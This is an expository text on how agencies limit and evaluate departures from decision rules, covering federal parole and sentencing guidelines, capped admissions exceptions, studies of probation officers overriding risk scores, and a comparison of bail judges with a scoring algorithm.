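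The federal parole manual does not let examiners cite a low risk of reoffending as a reason to go below the range for the best risks. The bottom of that range already assumes that a prisoner with the top score of 10 will commit no new crime. Examiners may still release him earlier for another reason, such as a grave illness.

Section 2.80 limits the size of some departures by requiring the Commission to rescore the prisoner. A man serving a sentence for robbery, with a salient factor score of 5 and no earlier violent felony, gets two points for being a fair risk and two for violence in his current offence. His total of 4 gives a range of 12 to 18 months, which the Commission adds to the time before he becomes eligible for parole. If the Commission thinks he is a worse risk than his total indicates, it has to decide which total would fit him better. A total of 5 would mean 18 to 24 months,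 and 6 would mean 36 to 48. The Commission therefore has to compare him with other prisoners and cannot add months by intuition alone.

But the section does not prevent the Commission from choosing a much higher total, and in extreme cases the Commission may decline to consider parole at all. The duty to rescore also applies only when the Commission considers someone a worse risk, so there is no similar reference point for the size of a reduction when it considers someone a better risk.

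A fixed limit on departures, such as six months either way, would be simpler. In Dietvorst's experiments, people accepted a forecasting model almost as readily under tight limits as under loose ones. But a tight limit would be inadequate for a prisoner who can no longer walk after a stroke. Agencies can allow for both ordinary and exceptional cases by scrutinising larger departures more closely. When an Ohio panel wants to push back an agreed release date by more than nine months because of misconduct in prison, it must refer the case to a review panel. Under section 2.20, the most serious federal offences have no upper limit, but the Commission must specify its reasons if it exceeds the lower limit by more than 48 months.

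### A limit on the number of departures

The University of California lets its campuses admit some applicants who do not meet its minimum course and grade requirements, but it caps their number. Under this policy, called admission by exception, these students may make up no more than 6 per cent of newly enrolled first-year students, with up to 4 per cent for disadvantaged students and up to 2 per cent for others. The cap keeps exceptions rare, and the division stops other applicants from taking places meant for disadvantaged students.

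A cap does not ensure that the exceptions are justified. In September 2020 the California State Auditor reported that four of the university's campuses had admitted 64 applicants over six academic years because of connections to donors or staff, 22 of them as student athletes. The audit covered admissions generally, not just admission by exception, but a limit of 6 per cent would do little to prevent such a small number of favours. To catch them, somebody has to compare the stated reason for an admission with the applicant's record.

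Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how a decision-maker should ration departures under a cap. In their model, a caseworker decides *T* cases one after another and may depart in at most *K* of them. In each case, she sees how much good a departure would do and must decide whether to depart before seeing the next case. If she saves the departure, she may find a better use for it later, or she may never use it. Her best policy is to depart only if the gain is at least the value of having one more departure available for the remaining cases.

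The smallest interesting example has two cases and one departure. Suppose that half of all cases offer no gain from departing, and that the gains in the other half are spread evenly between 0 and 10. In the second case, she has no reason to save the departure, so she uses it if there is any gain at all. The average gain is then

½ × 0 + ½ × 5 = 2.5.

Saving the departure is worth 2.5 to her, so she should depart in the first case only if the gain is at least 2.5. The chance of a gain that large is ½ × ¾, or 37.5 per cent.

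The same reasoning works backwards through longer sequences. With three cases left, the threshold is the average of whichever is larger, the next case's gain or 2.5. Each additional case repeats the calculation with the previous threshold in place of 2.5. The table shows the results for one remaining departure.

| Cases left, including the present one | Smallest gain that justifies departing | Chance of departing now |
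|---|---|---|
| 1 | any gain | 50% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 3.9 | 30.5% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 22.5% |
| 10 | 7.2 | 13.9% |

A cap therefore creates a fairness problem. A person whose case offers a gain of 4 should get a departure if three cases remain, but not if ten remain. Two people with identical cases can get different decisions because one came in January and the other in December, even if the caseworker makes no mistakes.

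Pokharel and colleagues' main theorem is that the size of the gains does not affect how often the caseworker should depart. If every gain became ten times as large, the thresholds would rise tenfold too. The shape of the distribution does matter, because she should wait if a few cases offer enormous gains, but waiting brings little if most gains are similar. In simulations with 20 cases and five departures, the caseworker following the best policy saved most departures for the end when gains were very unequal and used them at a nearly constant rate otherwise.

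The model assumes that the caseworker sees each gain correctly, so a cap can only do harm. In the two-case example, she gains a total of 5 on average if she may depart in both cases. If she may depart in only one, she averages about 3.9 by using the threshold and 3.75 by departing at the first gain she sees, however small. An agency would impose a cap because it expects some departures to be mistakes, which the model doesn't include.

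When a decision-maker makes mistakes, a cap on departures helps if she saves her departures for the cases where she is most likely to be right. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment could not have done this, since they changed the worst forecasts less often than the rest. A cap would have reduced the number of changes they made without improving their choice of which forecasts to change. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that a caseworker who doesn't know the gain exactly could apply the threshold to the gain she expects, but they leave this for later work.

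They also looked for signs of rationing in records from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers placed each household either in an emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which gives more support but is scarcer. The caseworkers used their own judgment and had no formal scoring tool, so the researchers reconstructed a rule by training a small decision tree to predict the usual placement from 34 facts about each household. They counted every placement that differed from the prediction as a departure.

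Caseworkers' departures from the tree's predictions varied with the supply of places. When more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to downgrade a household, meaning to send it to a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing. A typical increase of 4.4 households leaving transitional housing went with 19 per cent lower odds of a downgrade. A typical increase in exits from shelters went with 16 per cent higher odds of a downgrade and 16 per cent lower odds of an upgrade from shelter to transitional housing. More exits from transitional housing also went with more upgrades, but this could be due to chance.

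Caseworkers also departed more often early in the week and the fiscal year. The odds of a departure were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41 per cent lower in December than in October, when the fiscal year begins. In the model, people use departures early if the gains are fairly similar. But Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern, for instance if households that wait over the weekend arrive in worse condition on Monday.

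These records are weak evidence about caps. St. Louis had no formal limit on departures, the caseworkers never saw the reconstructed rule, and the researchers could not observe how much good a departure did. The link between departures and free places fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that caseworkers use transitional housing when it is available. An agency that wants to keep departures rare may do better to set a target rate and examine the reasons when staff exceed it, because staff could then still grant a true exception late in the year, when a cap might already have been reached.

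### How federal sentencing became less strict

The federal sentencing guidelines have had strict departure rules at some times and loose ones at others. Their sentencing ranges mainly express how much punishment an offence deserves, so departure rates measure how closely judges followed the ranges but don't measure accuracy.

At first the ranges were binding. A judge could depart only for a circumstance "of a kind, or to a degree," that the Commission had not adequately considered, and had to give specific reasons in court and in writing. How strictly these limits applied also depended on the appeal courts. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled in *Koon* that appeal courts should defer to trial judges' departures, and in 2003 Congress passed the PROTECT Act, which required appeal courts to review departures afresh. The U.S. Sentencing Commission counts both as significant changes in the law.

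The largest change came in January 2005, when the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that binding guidelines were unconstitutional. Judges still had to calculate the range, but could then choose a different sentence after weighing the general purposes and factors in the sentencing statute. Lawyers call a sentence outside the range on this basis a "variance". The old departure provisions stayed in the guidelines, so judges had two ways to leave the range.

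The table shows the share of sentences within the guideline range. The figures for the first two periods come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission, and the rest come from its *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*.

| Period | Sentences within the range |
|---|---|
| January 2005 (after *Booker*) to early December 2007 | 61.3% |
| December 2007 to September 2008 | 59.2% |
| Fiscal year 2016 | 48.6% |
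| Fiscal year 2022 | 41.9% |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 51.5% |

Some districts changed far more than others. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guideline Departure Rate by Circuit and District*, judges in the Eastern District of Virginia sentenced within the guideline range in 93.3 per cent of cases in the last months before *Booker*. In fiscal 2025, the figure was 54.4 per cent.

The recent national rise in the share of sentences within the range could reflect a change in the mix of cases rather than greater compliance by judges. In fiscal 2025, immigration offences made up 38 per cent of cases, and judges sentenced 69.8 per cent of them within the range, compared with about 40 per cent of all other cases. Prosecutors also sought or agreed to a reduction in about a quarter of all cases, often because the defendant had helped them or pleaded guilty early, so not every sentence outside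 the range was the judge's own idea.

Apart from those reductions, judges used variances 14,239 times in fiscal 2025 and the old departure provisions only 1,182 times. Variances were more common because a departure had to satisfy the Commission's detailed tests, while a variance could rest on almost anything relevant about the offence or the defendant. The Supreme Court made variances easier still to use in *Irizarry* in 2008, when it held that a judge considering one did not have to give the parties the advance notice that the rules required for a departure.

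The U.S. Sentencing Commission eventually gave up the stricter route. Its *2025 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2025) removed the step at which judges had to consider departures. Since 1 November 2025, judges have calculated the range and then gone directly to the statutory factors. The amendment deleted most departure provisions but kept reductions for defendants who help the prosecution and for early disposition programmes. The Commission meant the change to be "outcome neutral", and judges may still rely on any fact that once justified a departure. The figures for fiscal 2025 end a month before the amendment took effect, so they cannot show whether it was neutral.

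Judges have nevertheless lost some guidance. The four conditions for family responsibilities, for example, now appear only in the Commission's compilation of deleted text, and no judge has to apply them. By 2025 few judges were using such tests anyway, since they could reach the same sentence more easily through a variance. An agency that writes demanding conditions into a departure clause should therefore check whether its staff have an easier way around the rule, such as a general power to consider all the circumstances.

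## Checking accuracy in probation and parole supervision

Once a departure clause has been in use for a few years, an agency can check whether the departures made its forecasts better or worse. This is easiest in probation and parole, because the people under supervision live in the community and police records show who has a new arrest. A court that decides on bail learns how a defendant behaves only if it releases him. The analyst records two risk levels for each person, the one the rule assigned and the one that applied after any departure. After a year or two, she computes the AUC of each set of levels, which measures how well it ranked people. If the AUC is lower for the levels that applied after departures, the officers' changes made the ranking worse.

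This test compares a rule that has the clause with the same rule followed strictly. It cannot show how either would compare with a rule that officers ignore, or with officers deciding without a score.

### The federal clause

The largest test of this kind, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), covers 259,571 people on US federal probation or under supervision after prison. Officers first assessed them between August 2012 and July 2017 with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which has 15 items on topics such as criminal history, employment and drug use. Scores of 0 to 5 are low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 to 18 high. The risk level guides how closely an officer supervises the person.

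Officers may choose another level if they think the score misstates the risk. Under judicial policy, departures should be relatively rare, and there are four categories of people for whom they may be made: people convicted of sexual offences, persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. For a case-by-case departure, the officer must write a comprehensive justification. A supervisor must approve both kinds of departure.

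Officers departed from the score in 27,480 cases, or 10.6 per cent. Sexual offences accounted for 12,321 of these, the other listed categories for 1,931, and case-by-case departures for 13,228. Only about 250 departures lowered a person's level. Officers lowered the level of 33 of the roughly 22,000 people the score rated as high risk.

The listed-category departures for sexual offences were also by far the largest. They put 93 per cent of the people concerned at the high level, including nine in ten of those with a low score. In case-by-case departures, officers moved about three quarters of the low scorers up by a single level. Policy at the time recommended starting people convicted of sexual offences at the top level while the officer investigated them, and lowering the level later if they proved not to be dangerous. An officer who followed this advice was taking a precaution and may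 not have thought the person high-risk. The federal policy has since changed, and officers now finish the background investigation before they assign a level.

### Ranking the same people twice

Cohen and colleagues counted arrests for a new felony or misdemeanour within 24 months, but not breaches of supervision conditions. The table shows the 13,228 people with case-by-case departures, grouped first by score and then by the level their officers chose.

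| Level | Rearrest rate, by score | Rearrest rate, after departure | People, by score | People, after departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | 9.7% | 6,851 | 175 |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% | 7.6% | 4,426 | 5,169 |
| Moderate | 29.3% | 18.1% | 1,919 | 3,731 |
| High | 18.8% | 21.7% | 32 | 4,153 |

The score separated these people well, apart from the 32 at the high level, who are too few to support much of a conclusion. After the departures, the low/moderate group had a lower rearrest rate than the low group, and the rates for the moderate and high groups were less than four percentage points apart. Nearly everyone in the new low/moderate group had a low score, and their rearrest rate of 7.6 per cent is about what one would expect from that score.

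The AUC among these people fell from 0.67 to 0.63. It fell from 0.67 to 0.56 among everyone whose level an officer changed for any reason. It fell most in the sexual-offence departures, from 0.66 to 0.51, and least in the other listed categories, from 0.63 to 0.60.

The AUC of 0.51 is weaker evidence against these departures than it looks, because officers had put 93 per cent of this group at the high level, which leaves almost nothing to rank. If all those people had had a 40 per cent chance of rearrest, the high level would have been right for them, but the AUC would still have been close to 0.5. The rearrest rate is better evidence. Of the people these departures placed at the high level, 13.8 per cent had a new arrest, compared with 18.9 per cent of everyone in the study.

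An agency also needs to know how much the clause affects its whole caseload, since nine people in ten keep the level the rule gave them. An earlier federal study, *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016), reports one-year arrest rates for 58,524 people by the level the rule gave them and by their level after any departure. These figures yield an AUC of about 0.70 for the scores and about 0.67 after departures, counting ties as half. The departures thus removed roughly an eighth of the score's advantage over guessing, although officers changed fewer than one level in ten.

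The 2020 study by Cohen and colleagues also includes a matched comparison of 25,180 people whose supervision level an officer had changed with the same number whose level nobody had changed. The two groups were alike in their scores on each part of the PCRA, in age, sex and race, and in where they lived. The odds of rearrest were 57 per cent lower for the people with departures. But the calculation also held the final supervision level constant, so it compared someone whom an officer had moved up to high with people whose own scores were high. The result means that the people whom officers moved up were much safer than others at their new level, but it does not show that they were safer than others with the same score.

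The few downward departures look more accurate. All 175 people in the bottom group after departure were there because an officer had lowered their level. Most came from the low/moderate group, and their rearrest rate was about half of that group's. The number of people is small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Officers lowered levels so rarely that they may have done it only on very strong evidence, which is the standard Meehl thought people should apply to broken-leg cases.

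### The reasons that officers gave

Cohen and colleagues could classify the written reasons for 11,502 of the case-by-case departures. Officers could give more than one reason. They cited substance abuse in 25 per cent of these departures, mental health in 14 per cent, and failure to comply with conditions and a violent history in 12 per cent each. They cited criminal history, a history of sexual offending and being new to supervision in about 10 per cent each, and electronic monitoring of the person's location in 9 per cent.

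More than half of the reasons concerned facts that the PCRA already scores, such as drug problems and criminal record. Cohen and colleagues think the officers believed the instrument gave these facts too little weight. If so, the officers were combining the same facts in their own way, which people did badly in the lens model studies. Other reasons had little to do with risk. Some officers apparently raised the supervision level to reflect the extra work of monitoring someone's location or collecting a fine.

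Hardly any of these reasons resembles a broken leg. The clause required written reasons and a supervisor's approval, two of the safeguards that drafters rely on most, yet supervisors approved thousands of departures that counted the same fact twice. We do not know how many they refused. Requiring reasons probably does little unless somebody checks each one against the items in the score.

A further 36 per cent of the case-by-case departures were made for reasons that belonged in a listed category. For example, officers wrote long accounts of a person's mental illness when they could have ticked a box. Cohen and colleagues suspect that officers felt a box left no room for their own assessment. The AUC of 0.63 therefore doesn't measure case-by-case judgment alone. The 2016 study had the same problem, so Cohen and colleagues moved 45 per cent of 3,121 supposedly case-by-case departures into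 the listed categories before analysing them. An agency that tests its own clause should also sort departures by the reasons officers wrote, not the box they ticked.

### Other agencies

Most of the other tests come from Canada and use one of two related instruments, the LS/CMI for adults and the YLS/CMI for young people. Both let staff depart from the instrument's result. The *YLS/CMI User Manual* (2021), for instance, leaves the final decision to the professional responsible for the young person.

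In *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) tested the adult instrument on more than 26,000 people. Staff raised the risk level for 14.9 per cent and lowered it for 1.6 per cent, and the adjusted levels predicted every kind of reoffending less well. In a later study, the same team found a significant loss of accuracy among both Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people. Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent tested the same instrument in 2018 on a smaller Canadian sample, in which staff lowered 144 levels and raised 93. The AUC among these people fell too. Caution alone therefore cannot explain the poor departures, although Guay and Parent report that upward and downward departures gave different results.

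A 2016 study of young people by Fred Schmidt and others found that departures were very common and always upward, and that prediction was worse with them. Schmidt, Killen and colleagues studied a larger group in *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* (2024). The instrument predicted reoffending well overall, but prediction was no better than chance for the young people whose level an officer had changed.

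Two studies of young people found no clear harm to accuracy from departures. In Ohio, *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty, 2017) found that the original risk levels predicted better than the adjusted ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. In Québec, *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) found that AUC was slightly higher after departures, by 0.005 to 0.046 depending on the outcome, but this difference could also have been due to chance.

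| Study | People | Departure rate | Prediction after departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wormith and colleagues | 1,905 adults convicted of sexual offences | 35.1% | Worse |
| Wormith and colleagues | 24,245 adults convicted of other offences | 15.1% | Worse |
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 adults | 6.5% | Worse among those whose level changed |
| Schmidt and others, 2016 | 204 youths with sexual offences | 74% | Worse |
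| Schmidt and others, 2016 | 184 youths with other offences | 41.6% | Worse |
| Schmidt and colleagues, 2024 | 1,259 youths | 10.8% | At chance among those whose level changed |
| McCafferty | 11,008 youths | 7% | Slightly worse, perhaps by chance |
| Parent and colleagues | 597 youths | about 33% | Slightly better, perhaps by chance |

McCafferty's result is weaker support for departures than it seems. When staff depart in only 7 per cent of cases, the other cases have the same level in both rankings, so even poor departures can barely change the AUC for the whole caseload. The Québec result deserves more weight, because staff there changed a third of all levels without detectably reducing accuracy. But the instrument already predicted poorly in that agency, and weak predictions are harder to make worse. Staff there were also somewhat more likely to raise the level of Black youths than of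 white youths with the same initial level.

Most of these studies count arrests or convictions of any kind, but officers may worry about violent and sexual crimes in particular. In the 2016 federal study, the pattern was the same for violent arrests alone. Low scorers whom officers moved up to high had a violent arrest rate of 0.6 per cent within a year, the same as low scorers whom officers left alone. In Minnesota, prison staff often depart from an instrument designed to predict sexual crimes. Duwe and Rocque (2018), in *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism*, followed 650 people released there in 2012 after sexual offences and found that the staff's departures made the predictions significantly worse.

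Judges have done no better. Most federal sentencing departures can't be checked against later crimes because they are not forecasts, but one kind was a forecast. The guidelines sort defendants into categories by criminal history, and a judge could depart if the category misrepresented how likely the defendant was to offend again. *Criminal History and Criminal Livelihood* (2005), a chapter of the guidelines, required a judge who departed downward to explain in writing why the category substantially overstated the seriousness of the defendant's record or the risk of another offense.

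Krauss (2004), in *Adjusting risk of recidivism*, tested departures that judges had made for this reason. He worked backwards from each sentence to the criminal history category it implied, then compared how well the official and implied categories predicted reoffending. The official categories predicted poorly, which left plenty of room for improvement, yet the judges' departures made prediction even worse. People with longer sentences have less time at liberty to reoffend, which could make a justified upward departure look mistaken. But Krauss found the same result over the ten years after sentencing and over a uniform six-year follow-up, so unequal follow-up is unlikely to explain it.

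Cohen and colleagues still do not recommend abolishing the federal clause. They want officers to use it sparingly, and cite developers of such instruments who suggest a departure rate of at most 10 per cent, or even 2 to 3 per cent. But they expect that without a clause, officers might supervise low-risk people more closely than the assigned level requires, or change answers on the form to get the score they want. A falsified score would do more damage than a recorded departure, because the agency could no longer tell what the rule would have recommended on the true answers.

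### Whether supervision hides correct departures

A serious objection to all of these studies is that closer supervision may prevent crimes, so a correct decision to raise someone's supervision level can look like a mistake. Suppose an officer rightly judges that a woman with a low score has a 30 per cent chance of rearrest. The officer moves her to a higher level, sees her every week and finds her a place in drug treatment, and the risk drops to 8 per cent. When she is not rearrested, the analyst records the departure as a mistake.

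Cohen and colleagues reply that the total rearrest rate was 15.0 per cent for both the original and the adjusted levels, so in their view officers had only moved the same cases between levels. The reply fails because both totals count the same arrests among the same 27,480 people. They would be equal however many crimes supervision had prevented.

The 2016 study has better evidence because it recorded how often officers had contact with each person, or with others such as employers and relatives. The table leaves out the few downward departures.

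| Level by score | Level after any departure | People | Contacts per month | Rearrest within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 17,881 | 1.1 | 4.0% |
| Low | Low/moderate | 928 | 1.6 | 3.6% |
| Low | Moderate | 358 | 2.1 | 4.8% |
| Low | High | 1,272 | 3.1 | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | Low/moderate | 21,593 | 1.7 | 10.9% |
| Low/moderate | Moderate | 787 | 2.3 | 12.6% |
| Low/moderate | High | 1,157 | 3.3 | 10.8% |
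| Moderate | Moderate | 10,197 | 2.5 | 21.0% |
| Moderate | High | 907 | 3.7 | 21.0% |
| High | High | 3,350 | 3.3 | 32.0% |

Officers made about the same number of contacts with the low scorers they moved up to high as with the people whose own scores were high, yet 4.2 per cent of the first group and 32 per cent of the second had a new arrest. Supervision therefore cannot explain the difference. Treatment is unlikely to explain it either, since the probation office paid for treatment for 55 per cent of all the low scorers whose level officers changed and for 49 per cent of the high scorers. The matched comparison is therefore useful after all, because people at the same final level got similar supervision. Officers were wrong if they thought the low scorers they moved up belonged with the high scorers.

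A weaker version of the objection is still possible. Perhaps the low scorers whom officers moved to high would have had a rearrest rate of 6 per cent without the extra supervision, which brought it down to 4.2. The officers would then have been right that these people were somewhat riskier than their scores suggested. The table cannot rule this out. But in all six groups that officers moved up, the rearrest rate was within two percentage points of the rate for people whose scores put them at the same original level and whom officers did not move. The extra supervision would have had to offset the extra risk almost exactly in every group. A simpler explanation is that the officers detected little extra risk and the extra supervision prevented few arrests.

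If that is right, the departures wasted a good deal of time. Together, the people whom officers moved up had about 6,700 more contacts a month than the usual rate for their original level. That is 6 per cent of all contacts, enough to give every person with a high score two more each month. Some of this work may have been unavoidable, because courts impose special conditions on many people convicted of sexual offences.

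Closer supervision does not necessarily prevent crime. Doleac and LaForest (2022) point out that it can connect people with services that help with work and housing but also burdens them, for instance by making them take time off work to meet an officer. They treat the net effect as an empirical question.

The apparent accuracy of departures also depends on which outcomes an agency counts. Closer supervision uncovers more breaches of conditions, so if an agency counted every return to prison as a failure, upward departures could seem correct merely because they led to closer supervision. The Cato Institute's *The Impacts of Parole Supervision* compares people who left Illinois prisons shortly before and after a reform of parole supervision. The reform cut returns to prison within a year by 9 to 10 percentage points, almost entirely because fewer people went back for breaking a condition.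 Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by not counting such breaches.

### Better outcomes without better predictions

An officer may move someone to a higher level of supervision because she thinks it will help him, whether or not she thinks the score understates his risk. The test so far has treated such a departure as a forecast of risk.

Suppose an officer has time to supervise only one of two parolees closely. The first has a 60 per cent chance of rearrest under ordinary supervision and 58 per cent under close supervision. The second has a 30 per cent chance under ordinary supervision, but close supervision would cut it to 10 per cent because his trouble comes from drinking and she can get him treated. Under the rule, the first man gets the place because his risk is higher, and the expected number of rearrests is 0.58 + 0.30 = 0.88. If she departs from the rule and gives the place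 to the second man, the expected number falls to 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70.

Her departure is good, but it would do badly in the accuracy test. She has put the lower-risk man at the higher level of supervision, and the more the supervision helps him, the more mistaken her departure will look. A risk score ranks people by how likely they are to reoffend, but scarce supervision does the most good when officers rank people by how much it would reduce that likelihood. The two rankings won't necessarily agree, although they sometimes do. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, someone at higher risk may gain more from a programme, especially if their problems are treatable.

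*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) looked for effects on outcomes among people on parole in Georgia. The state's score runs from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision up to 5, high supervision from 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. The study covered 8,352 people with scores of 5, 6, 8 or 9, all one point away from a different recommendation. Officers raised the level for 1,254 of them and lowered it for 941.

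Within three years, 55 per cent of the people whom officers had moved up were rearrested, compared with 62 per cent of those whose officers followed the score and 63 per cent of those moved down. After adjustment for recorded differences between the groups, upward departures were associated with a rearrest rate 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower. Downward departures had no significant effect. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers picked out people who benefited from closer supervision, and saved time on others without increasing crime.

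They base this causal claim partly on the random assignment of officers to parolees. Random assignment could support a strong test. If some officers raise levels often and others hardly ever, and chance decides which officer a parolee gets, then a difference in rearrests between their caseloads must come from how the officers work. But the equation behind the published results contains no information about officers. It compares the people whom officers moved to another level with the people whom they left alone. Random assignment makes officers' caseloads similar to one another, but the people an officer selects for a departure may still differ from the rest of her caseload.

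The people whom officers moved up were about a year older than those whose officers followed the score, and had fewer earlier arrests for felonies, property crimes and drugs. These differences would tend to lower their rearrest rate under any supervision. But they also had more convictions for violence and had spent longer in prison. Assamidanov and Powell take this to mean that officers chose the riskier people, so that the true benefit is even larger than the estimate, but it could equally be smaller. The estimated benefit shrank from 8.0 to 6.0 points when they allowed for criminal history, and unrecorded differences may remain. The lowest estimate, 5.2 points, is hard to interpret because it also adjusts for what happened during supervision, which the departure itself may have changed.

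The Georgia figures would count against upward departures in an accuracy test, because officers assigned higher supervision levels to people who then had fewer arrests. Assamidanov and Powell count the same gap in the officers' favour. The right interpretation depends on how many arrests the people moved up would have had at their original level, which neither kind of study observed.

An agency could test this with a lottery. Whenever a supervisor was ready to approve an upward departure, chance would decide whether it took effect. The agency could then compare the people who were moved up with those who were not, to see what the closer supervision achieved. It could also compare those not moved up with others at the same level for whom no officer had proposed a departure. Both groups would get the same supervision, so a higher rearrest rate in the first group would mean that officers had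 recognised a risk the score missed. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in rearrests from 20 to 15 per cent, the agency would need about 900 people on each side of the lottery. At the rate in the 2020 study, federal officers make that many case-by-case departures in about eight months. The agency would have to exempt emergencies, such as a credible threat to a former partner, so it would learn nothing from the lottery about the departures that are probably the easiest to justify.

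## Checking accuracy in bail, child protection and hiring

A bail court cannot check its departures the way a probation office can, because it never learns whether a defendant it jailed would have missed his court date. An employer also never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. These outcomes are selectively observed, meaning that an agency sees them only for the cases it decided one way.

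Suppose a rule recommends releasing 800 of 1,000 defendants and detaining the other 200. The judge releases 100 of the people the rule would detain and detains 100 of those it would release, so she also releases 800. The table shows how many people in each group would commit misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) if released. One column assumes that the judge is good at spotting risk, and the other that she is bad at it. The table leaves out the 100 people both the judge and the rule would detain, since they do not affect the comparison.

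| Group of defendants | Number | Misconduct if the judge spots risk well | Misconduct if she spots it badly | Can the court see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and judge both release | 700 | 84 | 84 | Yes |
| Rule would detain, judge releases | 100 | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| Rule would release, judge detains | 100 | 40 | 10 | No |
| Everyone the judge releases | 800 | 109 | 109 | Yes |
| Everyone the rule would release | 800 | 124 | 94 | No |

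The court's records are identical for the good judge, whose departures prevent 15 cases of misconduct, and the bad judge, whose departures add 15. Either judge's departures reduce misconduct only if more than 25 of the 100 people detained against the rule's advice would have committed misconduct if released, which nobody observed because they were detained.

Simple comparisons can make the same judge look bad or good. Of the people she released against the rule's advice, 25 per cent committed misconduct, compared with 12 per cent of the other people she released, so her lenient departures look like mistakes. None of the people she detained against its advice committed any, so her harsh departures look perfect. An analyst might assume that these detained people would also have had a 12 per cent rate if released. The strict rule would then lead to 96 cases of misconduct, and the judge would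 seem to add 13. But this assumes that she cannot tell which of the people recommended for release are riskier, which is what the analyst wanted to find out.

### Comparing bail judges with an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm added up points for facts such as age and criminal record to score each defendant from 1 to 6 on two risks, missing court and being arrested again. It recommended detaining the roughly 16 per cent of defendants with the highest score for a new arrest and releasing everyone else.

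Judges departed from the recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. Of the defendants recommended for release, 12 per cent stayed in jail, and of those recommended for detention, 54 per cent were released. Judges could depart for any reason, so the recommendation was closer to advice than to a rule with a departure clause. But the law let them consider only the risk of misconduct, so Recht's objection to scoring decisions by accuracy alone is weaker here.

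Some of these judges released just over 70 per cent of defendants and others more than 95 per cent. A lenient judge may see more misconduct than a strict one even if she judges risk equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. A judge who departs from the algorithm only to release more people, but chooses them in the same order, would get the same result. She would do worse only if she chose riskier people.

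Some of the people with the lowest scores were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The judges worked in rotating shifts, so people arrested at about the same time were assigned to judges largely by chance, and each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released everyone below a certain score, the misconduct rate among those people would be a fair estimate for everyone below that score, including people other judges had detained.

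Not every score had such a judge, but many judges came close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the best-fitting line to a release rate of 100 per cent. For example, if judges who release 80 per cent of defendants see 12 per cent misconduct, and judges who release 90 per cent see 13 per cent, the line reaches 14 per cent when everyone is released. In the real data, it reached 14.7 per cent for all defendants and 13.8 per cent for those the algorithm recommended releasing. The researchers repeated this for many cut-off scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

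Without random assignment, the researchers would have had to allow for anything from none to all of the detained defendants committing misconduct if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

With it, they estimated that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. They also estimated that 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Random release would give a misconduct rate of about 14.7 per cent, the rate for all defendants, but the actual rate was 15.9 per cent. The judges therefore seem to have detained people who were, on average, less risky than those they released.

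Allowing for sampling error, probably at least 78 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The share who did worse than chance is much less certain, and could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 97 per cent. The differences between judges do not seem to be just luck, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half fairly well.

Judges may have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. On the cost measure, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Extending the line to a point that few judges reached is also open to question. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge at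 each score and assumed the most extreme possible outcomes for the remaining defendants, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse.

The study compares the judges' decisions with strict use of a rule, adjusted to release as many people as each judge did. It does not show whether the judges would have done better or worse without a score.

### What the better bail judges seemed to use

The researchers could not reliably rank individual judges, so they split them into those who very probably did worse than the algorithm and those with a better chance of beating it. On average, the defendants' misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points higher under the first group of judges than under the algorithm, and 1.5 points lower under the second.

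The better judges departed about as often as the weaker ones, and for people with similar scores and records. Years of experience, political affiliation and legal training did not clearly distinguish the two groups either. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

Angelova and colleagues then built a formula for each group that imitated the judges' decisions, using only facts that the algorithm also had. The two formulas performed almost equally well, and both did slightly worse than the original algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than their formula, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had, but the better judges did better than theirs, so they must have added something useful that the formula could not reproduce. This is unusually direct evidence that some decision-makers have valuable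 private information and use it well.

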